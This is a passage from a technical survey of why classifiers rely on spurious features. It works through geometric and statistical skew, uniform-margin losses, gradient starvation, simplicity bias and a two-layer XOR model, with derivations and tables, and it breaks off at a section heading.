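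All of these examples have the same core distance, so what makes the spurious feature worth using? The answer is that the model can fit the minority group through the noise. Take 5,000 training examples, of which 10 are in the minority group, with 4,000 noise inputs and $\mathcal{B} = 10$. The core feature alone would classify everything with a norm of 1. There is a much shorter solution:

1. Put a weight of 0.1 on the spurious feature. This adds 1 to each majority margin and subtracts 1 from each minority margin.
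2. Multiply each minority example's noise vector by its label, add up the ten results, and use $2/4{,}000$ times the sum as the noise weights. Each minority example overlaps strongly with its own noise, so its margin rises by about 2, to roughly 1.

The noise weights have a norm of about 0.1, which brings the norm of all the weights together to about 0.14. They also shift the majority margins at random, but typically by only about 0.1, because the majority examples' noise is nearly orthogonal to them. Scaling up all the weights to offset the worst of these shifts raises the norm to only a little over 0.2. A new minority example has different noise, so the noise weights don't cancel the effect of the spurious feature, and the example's margin is about −1 or lower.

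Puli and colleagues prove a precise version of this for a large enough training set of $n$ examples. They assume that the minority group has $k < n/10$ examples, the number of inputs $d$ is at least a constant times $k\log(3n)$, and $\mathcal{B}$ is greater than a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, the spurious feature contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the core feature does, so accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. A corollary extends this to models with fewer weights than training examples, where many researchers would not expect fitting through noise to be a problem.

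### How far do the two accounts differ?

Puli and colleagues object that the earlier theorem doesn't say when a positive spurious weight will push minority accuracy below chance. The criticism is fair, since the second row of the table above shows a positive spurious weight with no errors. They also describe the linear models of Nagarajan and colleagues as having more weights than training examples. This is true of the random-features experiment, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. The worked example has only two weights and could have any number of training animals.

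The two accounts have more in common than the criticism suggests. The theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues has one spurious input and treats all others as core features. If noise inputs count as core features in this loose sense, the data of Puli and colleagues also have a geometric skew. In the calculation above, fitting the ten minority examples using their noise inputs requires a norm of about 0.05, while fitting the whole dataset without the spurious feature requires a norm of nearly 1.

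The two cases differ in how the classifier fits the minority group. In the worked example, it uses the core feature, so it still classifies new minority animals correctly if they are easy to recognise. In the noise model, it has mostly memorised the minority examples, and the core feature helps little on new ones. The second case is worse for the user, but the norm ratio $\kappa$ doesn't distinguish it from the first.

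### Uniform margins

Puli and colleagues propose training the classifier to give every example the same margin instead. In their data, with fewer inputs than training examples, this rules out the spurious feature. Requiring equal margins gives one linear equation per example, and a classifier that uses only the core feature satisfies all of them. For a given margin, this is the only solution if the training set contains at least one minority example, because there are more equations than weights and the noise is random.

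To encourage this in practice, they tested four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. One of them follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin $u$ and then turns back, so that a margin of $m > u$ has the same loss as a margin of $2u - m$. Another is an existing method called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on the square of the model's output:

$$\ln(1 + e^{-m}) + \lambda\, h(x)^2$$

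The worst-group accuracies below are averages over two runs. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not, and its spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group.

| Dataset | ERM, tuned with group labels | Four margin losses, tuned with group labels | ERM, tuned without | Four margin losses, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
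| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat ERM on every dataset, which is encouraging, but two runs are few. The first CelebA figure for ERM also has a standard deviation of 9.4 points, about as large as the improvement. ERM's results on CelebA differed by more than 20 points between settings of the learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both make training unstable and so keep it from maximising margins. They support this with loss curves from two settings, which is some evidence but not much.

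The theory may also not describe these networks closely. It concerns the classifier with the smallest ordinary weight norm, but the experiments used Adam, which may approach a different solution. *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that Adam's bias towards large margins depends on the learning-rate schedule.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that controlling margins can't completely remove a classifier's reliance on the spurious feature, because that reliance can arise without any bias towards large margins. For linear networks, they prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, the decision boundary approaches the one from squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between the model's output and the label. Squared loss pulls every margin towards 1, but it can still lead to a large weight on the spurious feature.

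The reason is variation in the core feature, which Puli and colleagues had assumed away. In the worked example, the weights (0.4, 0.3) already give the nearest majority and minority animals equal margins of 1, so equal margins are no protection there. For a fuller calculation, suppose that core distances have mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$ in both groups, and that the background agrees with the label with probability $p$. Write $a = 2p - 1$. With unlimited data, the weights that minimise the squared loss are

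$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1-a^2}{1-a^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{a\,\sigma^2}{1-a^2+\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma = 0$, the spurious weight is zero, which agrees with Puli and colleagues. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.95$, the core weight is 0.43 and the spurious feature contributes 0.51, so even a minority animal of average core distance gets a margin of −0.08. This can happen even when the core feature determines the label perfectly, so that the core distance is always positive.

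Lim and colleagues found the same dependence on variation when they trained a small network on four clusters of points. Changing how many points each cluster had didn't move the decision boundary when the clusters were tight, but tilted it towards the larger clusters when they were spread out. Their proof covers only linear networks, data from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, and the limit of a very strong penalty. Controlling margins can still help, since spectral decoupling had the best average of the four losses on Waterbirds, almost 10 points above ERM. But images of birds vary a great deal within each species, so the guarantee that uniform margins remove the spurious feature doesn't apply to them.

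## Why does gradient descent keep a spurious weight long after fitting the data?

Geometric skew requires some variation in the core feature. The four-point dataset has none, so its max-margin classifier gives the background no weight. Yet when Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier with gradient descent on 2,048 examples of this kind, the background's share of the weight seemed to level off well above zero. The share was larger when the background agreed with the label more often.

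"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" calls the cause statistical skew. The background matches the label in most training examples, so the first gradient steps add weight to the background as well as to the core feature. Later steps are too small to make the background weight negligible in any practical amount of time.

### The weights over time

With the exponential loss, it is possible to solve for the weights exactly. Let $\mathcal{B} = 1$ and $b = 0$, and let $p$ be the majority group's share of the training set. Both weights start at zero and the steps are very small, so the training time $t$ is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Every majority example has the margin $m_{\text{maj}} = w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}}$ and every minority example has the margin $m_{\min} = w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}}$. The average loss is

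$$L = p\,e^{-m_{\text{maj}}} + (1-p)\,e^{-m_{\min}}$$

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how fast the loss falls as that weight grows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dw_{\text{core}}}{dt} &= p\,e^{-m_{\text{maj}}} + (1-p)\,e^{-m_{\min}}\\
\frac{dw_{\text{sp}}}{dt} &= p\,e^{-m_{\text{maj}}} - (1-p)\,e^{-m_{\min}}
\end{aligned}$$

At the start, both margins are zero, so both exponentials equal 1. The core weight therefore grows at a rate of 1 and the spurious weight at a rate of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. If $p = 0.5$, the two groups' contributions cancel and the spurious weight stays at zero. If $p = 0.9$, the spurious weight at first grows 80% as fast as the core weight.

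Adding the two equations gives the change in the majority margin, and subtracting them gives the change in the minority margin:

$$\frac{dm_{\text{maj}}}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-m_{\text{maj}}}, \qquad \frac{dm_{\min}}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-m_{\min}}$$

The first equation means that $e^{m_{\text{maj}}}$ grows at the constant rate $2p$. It starts at 1, so it equals $1 + 2pt$. The same reasoning applies to the minority margin, and taking logarithms gives

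$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1+2(1-p)t)$$

The core weight is half the sum of these two logarithms, and the spurious weight is half their difference. (The appendix of Nagarajan and colleagues leaves out the factor of one half in both weights, which cancels in the ratio, and inverts the fraction $p/(1-p)$ in the last line of the proof.)

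| Training time $t$ | Core weight, $p=0.9$ | Spurious weight, $p=0.9$ | Spurious ÷ core, $p=0.9$ | Spurious ÷ core, $p=0.6$ | Spurious ÷ core, $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

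In the experiment with 2,048 examples, the learning rate was 0.001 and each step used 32 examples. Reaching $t = 1{,}000$ would take a million steps, or more than 15,000 passes through the data.

In this model, the spurious weight rises towards $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 for $p = 0.9$, and never falls. At 1.10, each minority example has nine times the loss of a majority example, but there are only a ninth as many minority examples, so the two groups push the spurious weight equally hard in opposite directions. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight falls only because the core weight keeps growing.

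The core weight grows slowly because its rate of growth equals the loss, which is shrinking. For large $t$ the loss is about $1/t$ and the core weight is about $\ln(0.6t)$ when $p = 0.9$, so each additional unit of core weight multiplies the total training time by 2.7. Between $t = 1{,}000$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the loss falls by a factor of 1,000, but the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight only halves. The ratio would not reach 0.01 until about $t = 10^{48}$.

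The logistic loss gives much the same result, with a ratio of 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$. The spurious weight peaks at about 1.14 and then falls towards 1.10, so gradient descent removes a little of it, but growth in the core weight still accounts for nearly all of the drop in the ratio.

### When does the leftover weight cause errors?

The spurious weight causes no errors on the four points. The minority margin, $\ln(1+2(1-p)t)$, is positive as soon as training starts, so the classifier would lose no accuracy on a test set that reversed the correlation but kept the background at ±1. When Nagarajan and colleagues say that gradient descent fails on this dataset, they mean that the classifier relies on the background, which makes it vulnerable to other changes.

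The classifier can still fail when the background is more extreme, or the animal harder to recognise, than any in training. At $t = 1{,}000$ with $p = 0.9$, it labels a cow as a camel if the background value is below −5.8, or if the cow is on sand and its core value is below 0.17 instead of 1. At $t = 10$, these thresholds are −2.2 and 0.46, so smaller changes cause errors and stopping early makes the problem worse. A classifier can separate the training data perfectly long before the ratio of its spurious weight to its core weight is small.

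If the background feature is larger in magnitude than the core feature, the classifier can also misclassify minority examples for a while during training. With $\mathcal{B} = 2$ and $p = 0.9$, the growing core weight initially raises the minority margin at a rate of 1, but the growing spurious weight lowers it at a rate of 3.2. The classifier gets every minority example wrong until about $t = 3$. By then the majority examples have small losses and no longer dominate the updates, and the minority margin has started to rise.

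*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar pattern for the start of training in a simplified model. The majority group's learning always slows down, but the minority group's learning can speed up if the spurious feature is strong enough. In the four-point data, the minority margin likewise speeds up with $\mathcal{B} = 2$ but slows down with $\mathcal{B} = 1$.

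### The general rate

The slow fall of the ratio is an instance of a more general result. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on losses such as the exponential and logistic produces weights of the form

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\ln t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

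Here $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the max-margin solution, and the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The remainder doesn't have to vanish, because the first term eventually outgrows it. In the four-point data with $p = 0.9$, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is (1, 0) and the remainder approaches (−0.51, 1.10), so all the spurious weight comes from the remainder.

The direction of the weights approaches the max-margin direction at a rate of about $1/\ln t$, while the loss falls as $1/t$. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives the same logarithmic rate for the margin under the exponential loss with a fixed step size. This slow convergence is partly due to the step size. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites a result by Ji and Telgarsky in which much larger steps improve the rate to $1/t$.

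The general rate doesn't explain why a stronger correlation leaves more spurious weight behind. Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues adds the dependence on $p$. It applies to easy-to-learn tasks in which the core features have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority training examples, so there is no geometric skew. It assumes gradient descent on the exponential loss, with very small steps and weights that start at zero. Let $R(t)$ be the size of the spurious feature's contribution to an example's score, $\mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}}$, divided by the size of the core features' contribution. The informal version of the theorem then bounds this ratio from both sides:

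$$\frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;\lesssim\; R(t) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means that each bound holds up to a constant factor once $t$ is large enough.

The proof follows the spurious weight, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_{\text{sp}}}{dt} = \mathcal{B}\,A(t)\left(p\,e^{-\mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}}} - (1-p)\,e^{\mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}}}\right)$$

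where $A(t)$ is the average of $e^{-m}$ over the training examples, with $m$ the part of the margin that comes from the core features. This average is the same for both groups because their core features have the same distribution. The bracket is positive until the spurious contribution $\mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}}$ reaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the contribution can't go beyond that value. Dividing it by a core score that grows like $\ln t$ gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, Nagarajan and colleagues show that the spurious weight reaches some fixed positive value and remains at least that large.

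Both bounds are zero at $p = 0.5$ and rise with $p$. As $p$ approaches 1, the factor in front of $1/\ln t$ grows without limit only in the upper bound, although Nagarajan and colleagues describe this growth without that restriction. The numerator of the lower bound never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The full version also divides the lower bound by the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training example, so the lower bound is weak when some examples lie very far from the boundary. On the four points, the exact solution behaves like the upper bound, with the ratio close to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ divided by $\ln t$ for large $t$.

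### Separating the two skews

A real dataset with a small minority group usually has both skews, so we can't tell from poor results on minority examples which skew is responsible. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two effects by duplicating training examples.

For the digits, they took 30,000 MNIST images, again in two classes, and made two copies of each. They gave every image a second channel whose pixels all had the same value, either zero or a positive constant. This channel agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images formed the control dataset, in which both groups contained the same digit images. For the skewed dataset, they added 270,000 duplicates drawn at random from the majority group, making the ratio of majority to minority examples 10 to 1.

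As with the four points, extra copies of an example add no new margin requirements, so both datasets have the same max-margin classifier. This classifier ignores the spurious feature. To see why, suppose a digit gets a margin of $m$ from its core features. Its two copies require $m + \mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1$ and $m - \mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1$. Averaging these gives $m \ge 1$, so setting a nonzero spurious weight to zero would still meet every requirement and reduce the norm.

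Work on importance weighting, which multiplies the losses of some examples by larger factors than others, supports the same conclusion. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) notes that the max-margin solution depends only on where the examples lie, so repeating or reweighting them can't change it. In its experiments with unregularised networks, the effect of the importance weights faded as training went on. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) proves that under weak regularisation these weights don't affect the margin that training approaches, although they can affect how quickly training approaches it. Duplicating the majority group is equivalent to giving it a larger importance weight, so it should also change the path of training but not the limit.

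Nagarajan and colleagues trained a fully connected network on each digit dataset, then changed the strength of the spurious channel and its agreement with the label. The network trained on the skewed data lost more accuracy, whether the constant in the spurious channel had been 0.1 or 1 during training.

The two datasets also differ in size, so if both networks train for the standard 50 epochs, the one trained on the skewed data takes 5.5 times as many gradient steps. In the linear theory, extra steps reduce reliance on the spurious feature, so this difference should make the effect of the skew look smaller than it is. But a network may not follow the linear theory, and comparing the two after the same number of steps would have been cleaner.

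The CIFAR-10 version used the ten patterns of coloured lines from the earlier ResNet experiment. Nagarajan and colleagues made ten copies of each of 5,000 images and put a different pattern on each copy, so pattern and class were not associated in the 50,000 control images. They then added 405,000 duplicates of images whose pattern matched their class. They give the resulting ratio as 10 to 1, but 410,000 matching images and 45,000 others make it about 9 to 1. The ResNet trained on the skewed data was again less robust. Overall accuracy was low on both datasets because they contained only 5,000 distinct photographs.

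A further test used a linear model, to which the theory applies more directly. The model predicted obesity from data on people's height, weight and habits, with use of public transport as the artificial spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues built two training sets of 500 examples. Each had equal numbers of distinct people in the majority and minority groups, but duplicates raised the majority's share to 75% in one set and 85% in the other. Even after 10,000 epochs, far more than the model needed to fit the data, the share of the model's weight on public transport was still falling slowly towards a value near zero. It fell more slowly in the set with the 85% majority. They report the model's weights but not its accuracy, so the test confirms the slow convergence but doesn't show how much it harms performance.

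*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also gives evidence that networks keep a spurious feature, even when they never see the same example twice. It studies a two-layer network that receives new examples at every step. In the experiments, the network retained the spurious feature after learning the core one, and in some settings it used separate groups of neurons for the two. But the spurious feature is linear and the core feature is quadratic, so the core feature is also harder to learn. The result therefore isolates statistical skew less well than the duplication experiments, where a linear classifier could use the core features alone, at least in the obesity data.

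### The control that was not fully robust

In the CIFAR-10 control, every photograph appeared once with every line pattern, so neither skew was present to make a classifier rely on the lines. The ResNet trained on it still lost some accuracy when the lines changed. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes specific to how neural networks learn, but they don't identify one.

Part of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the tests varied the brightness of the lines beyond the values in the training images. An unfamiliar input can disturb a network even if the network has never associated it with any class. The duplication experiment can still detect an effect of statistical skew, because it compares two networks under the same changes. But we can't attribute all of the skewed network's drop in accuracy to the skew, since the control lost accuracy too.

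*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible mechanism. It studies tasks in which the core features determine the label and the background features are independent of it. It proves that a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, can still learn the background features. This happens because a neuron tends to become more active for one class than for the other. An update that strengthens the neuron's response to the core features of that class also strengthens its response to whatever background those examples contain. In a linear model, the two classes' contributions to the background weights cancel out, and the paper proves that linear networks don't have this problem.

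This could explain why the control failed for a ResNet even though the linear theory predicts no reliance. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the CIFAR-10 control, and their proof covers much smaller networks and a particular change, where background features that were positive in training become negative. One could test the explanation by training linear and ReLU networks on the control data and checking whether only the ReLU networks respond to the lines.

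*Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, by Lynch, Kaddour and Silva, reports another case like the control. They built a dataset without any spurious correlation that they could conceive of between interpretable factors, yet their classifiers still did worse on out-of-distribution data than on data from the training distribution. The dataset could still have contained a correlation involving a factor that people can't easily name, so the result doesn't completely rule out the two skews as an explanation. But it does make it less likely that balancing the factors people can name will be enough for a neural network.

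## Does the simpler feature win because it is learned first?

In the linear models so far, the background and the animal's shape were equally easy to use, because each was a number that the classifier could multiply by a weight. But in a photograph, a network can detect grass from the average colour, while it has to combine many edges to recognise a cow.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why this difference matters. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce classifiers that use simple features. Gradient starvation occurs when one feature has already reduced the loss, leaving little gradient for learning another. Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input, regardless of how well that feature predicts the label. Only gradient starvation treats the order of learning as a cause of the classifier's final reliance on a feature.

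### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. For example, a nearly linear rule based on colour separates white swans from all bears except polar bears. A rule based on shape could be almost perfect, but it needs a more complicated boundary.

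In one of their datasets, each input consists of 50 numbers. The first is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold separates the classes. The two classes alternate in five separate bands along each of the other 49, so a classifier using only one of those numbers needs four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to classify every example.

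To find out which numbers a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced some of them with values from other examples. They measured the effect with a score that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for perfect classification. The score fell to 0.5 when they replaced the simple number but stayed at 1.0 when they replaced all 49 complex ones, so the network had ignored the complex ones. They also tested images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, where zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. The network again used the simpler feature, the digit, and ignored the vehicle.

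A bias towards large margins doesn't easily explain this, at least if margin means distance in the input space. A boundary that uses only the first number passes within about 0.1 of some examples, and one that also used the bands would stay further away. These networks also left 49 useful features unused, whereas a linear classifier under geometric skew uses a feature it doesn't need.

Informativeness also doesn't explain why the networks rely on the first number. In another version, 10% of the examples had a first number between −0.1 and 0.1 that revealed nothing about the label. The networks still relied on the first number, even though a classifier that uses only this number can't get above 95% accuracy and any of the others would allow 100%.

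The main objection is that such work lacks a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this is why it uses partly artificial datasets. For example, nobody can count the linear pieces needed to recognise a cow. Other researchers measure simplicity differently, such as by how rapidly a function varies with its input, and the measures may not agree.

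The datasets without noise also have no minority group. A network that uses only the simple feature classifies every training example correctly, so training does little to make it learn anything else. The four-point data behave the same way at $p = 1$, where even the max-margin linear classifier uses the background. The noisy version is better evidence because the simple feature fails on some of its training examples.

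Simplicity bias can do harm even without a spurious feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that a model can do worse on one group than another, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex for the model. Poor accuracy on a group therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on a spurious correlation.

### Gradient starvation

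Pezeshki and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, study networks that stay close to a linear approximation around their starting weights. They say one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's eventual response to the second. They illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped enough that no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary. When a gap of 0.1 let a straight line separate them, the network learned an almost straight boundary and made little use of the curved shape.

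A linear classifier with two features shows the looser effect that the term often describes. Suppose that both features always agree with the label, but one has a value of ±3 and the other ±1. With the exponential loss and small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_{\text{strong}}}{dt} = 3e^{-m}, \qquad \frac{dw_{\text{weak}}}{dt} = e^{-m}, \qquad m = 3w_{\text{strong}} + w_{\text{weak}}$$

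If the weights start at zero, the margin is $m = \ln(1+10t)$. The strong feature always supplies 90% of it, since its weight and its value are both three times as large as the weak feature's. At $t = 100$, the weak feature contributes 0.69 to the margin, whereas it would have contributed $\ln(101) = 4.62$ on its own. It contributes less because the strong feature has reduced the loss, which shrinks the gradient on the weak feature's weight.

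In this example, the weights on both features grow from the start in a fixed ratio of 3 to 1, so the classifier doesn't learn the strong feature first. One feature can therefore suppress another without being learned earlier.

Minority examples limit how far this explanation applies. The spurious feature predicts the wrong label on these examples, so relying on it raises their loss and strengthens the gradient towards the core feature. Starvation can last only if the minority examples contribute very little to the total gradient, or if the network reduces their loss in some other way, such as memorising them through noise inputs, as in the data of Puli and colleagues.

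### Availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues (2024) distinguish a feature's availability from its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels. They generated datasets from two hidden features, varied the two properties independently, and measured how much a model relied on the more available but less predictive feature. Linear models showed relatively little bias toward that feature, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce it.

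The linear result makes sense when the classes overlap. Multiplying a feature's values by 3 divides its weight in the best linear classifier by 3 and leaves the predictions unchanged. The feature's scale then affects only how quickly training reaches that classifier. When the classes are separable, scale can also affect the solution, as it did for the max-margin classifier at $p = 1$.

One rough measure of a feature's availability is how much of the variation in the input it accounts for. Li and colleagues measured this on a version of Colored MNIST in which the label is the digit class and 90% of the images in each class share a colour. The difference between the two colours accounted for 25.43% of the pixel variance, and the difference between the two digit classes accounted for 16.61%.

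These published figures greatly understate the gap in availability between colour and shape, because the digit classes also differ in colour. If the colours are coded as +1 and −1, the average colour in a digit class is $\pm(0.9 - 0.1) = \pm 0.8$. This colour difference alone would make digit class account for about $0.8^2 \times 25.43\% = 16.3\%$ of the variance. The average difference in shape between the classes adds less than one percentage point.

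One feature can be more available to a network than another even when the two are equally complex. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, built a dataset of images with two handwritten digits each. The left digit determines the label, and the right digit is brighter and usually agrees with it. Recognising either digit is the same kind of task, yet networks trained with a low learning rate relied heavily on the brighter one.

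Li and colleagues object that Hermann and colleagues show reliance on shortcuts at initialisation but do not follow it later in training. An available feature could dominate early and then lose its influence, so researchers have to track both features over time to find out whether it does.

### How complexity changes the speed of learning

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, track both features using parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The parity of one string gives the label, and the parity of a shorter string usually matches the label. Knowing only some of a string's bits doesn't help predict its parity, so longer strings are harder to learn. String length therefore gives an adjustable measure of complexity that doesn't depend on what looks simple to a person.

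They found that networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was easier. But networks didn't always learn the spurious feature first and the core feature later, since they could learn both at once. The networks also kept the spurious feature after learning the core one, and used separate groups of neurons for the two. The theory describes the gradients when the layers are trained one at a time, so it doesn't give the final error of a network trained in the usual way.

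### The XOR model

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, proves results about the accuracy of a two-layer network whose layers train together. Each input has $d$ coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. The third coordinate equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the minority group's share of the data. The other coordinates are noise.

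The network's output is an average over its neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \max(0,\, \mathbf{w}_j \cdot x)$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons, and neuron $j$ has input weight vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ and output weight $a_j$. Training uses the logistic loss and new examples at every step.

The third coordinate agrees with the label on most examples, so every neuron's weight on it receives a steady push from the first step. The XOR rule gives a much weaker push. Reversing the signs of both the first and second coordinates leaves the label unchanged, so their effects on an active neuron cancel out on average. The two coordinates affect the gradient only on examples where they decide whether the neuron is active, and such examples are rare when the neuron's weights on these coordinates are small compared with its other weights.

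LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases, with $\eta$ as the learning rate:

1. Phase Ia lasts about $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\eta$ steps. Some neurons start with a weight on the third coordinate whose sign is opposite to that of their output weight, so they work against the correlation. By the end of this phase, the two signs match in every neuron.
2. Phase Ib lasts about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps. The weight on the third coordinate grows exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but from a start that is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. By the end, the network predicts the value of the third coordinate on nearly every input. Its margins are positive for the majority group and negative for the minority group.
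3. Phase II takes up most of the training. The spurious weight continues to grow, but more slowly, because the majority examples now have small losses. The XOR weights barely grow.

In Phase I, the network learns the spurious feature faster, but this does not yet hold back the XOR weights. The suppression begins in Phase II and has two causes. First, the majority examples have small losses and so contribute little gradient, an effect called gradient starvation. Second, because the spurious weight is large, the first two coordinates less often determine whether a neuron is active, which has no counterpart in a linear model. In this network, the order of learning does affect which feature determines the predictions.

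The main theorem gives the accuracy of the network after about $\log d/\eta$ steps. For some constant $C$, with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$,

$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C}$$

As the number of coordinates grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Without the spurious coordinate, the same amount of training would be enough to learn XOR. The theorem doesn't cover longer training.

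The theorem also requires the minority share $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the share must shrink toward zero as the dimension $d$ grows. A fixed share of 5% breaks this condition once $d$ is large enough. But the minority examples can still be numerous. The theorem assumes batches much larger than $d(\log d)^6$, so with $\lambda = 1/(\log d)^2$, each batch would contain far more than $d(\log d)^4$ minority examples on average. The failure occurs because these examples contribute only a small share of the gradient. Geometric skew, by contrast, can fade once there are enough minority examples, whatever their share.

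### What happens when the minority share stays fixed?

The condition on $\lambda$ keeps the spurious weight growing throughout Phase II. When the minority share is fixed, this growth stops at a margin of about $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where the two groups' pushes on the weight balance, as in the four-point data. For $\lambda = 0.1$, this margin is about 2.2. If the spurious weight overshoots that point, it falls again, and the XOR weights can start to grow.

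LaBonte and Muthukumar observed this in simulations with 100 coordinates, 10 neurons and batches of 5,000. When the minority share was large enough, the spurious weight rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR around step 500. With 50 neurons and a large minority share, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. But in a run with a 10% minority share, the spurious feature remained dominant and the XOR weights stayed small.

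They also derive a formula for a single idealised neuron whose spurious weight has already reached its equilibrium. Write $\gamma^* = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ for the equilibrium margin. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate $R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$, and it overtakes the spurious weight after a training time of

$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{R}\ln\frac{\sqrt{\gamma^*}}{\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{XOR}}(0)\|}$$

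With a starting XOR weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| Minority share $\lambda$ | Equilibrium margin $\gamma^*$ | Growth rate $R$ | Steps until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.19 | 427 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 226 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.40 | 253 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.28 | 368 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.09 | 1,180 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.01 | about 8,070 |

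For small minority shares, the delay grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. If this holds for whole networks, the spurious feature's lead is temporary, but training may end before the network learns the core feature.

In the first row, the minority share is 40%, so the spurious correlation is weak and XOR should be easier to learn than at 25%, yet the formula gives a longer delay. As $\lambda$ approaches 50%, where there is no spurious correlation, the formula's delay becomes infinite, even though the network can learn XOR in that case. This happens because the idealised neuron's output weight is tied to its spurious weight, so a neuron without a spurious weight can't learn anything. The formula therefore can't be right for weak correlations, though it may be a reasonable guide for strong ones.

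LaBonte and Muthukumar describe the evidence for a fixed minority share as preliminary. Their theorem covers two-layer networks, inputs of ±1 and one feature of each kind. A network that trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset could also memorise its minority examples before learning the core feature, and then the gradient that lets the network learn XOR in the simulations would disappear.

### Do larger steps help?

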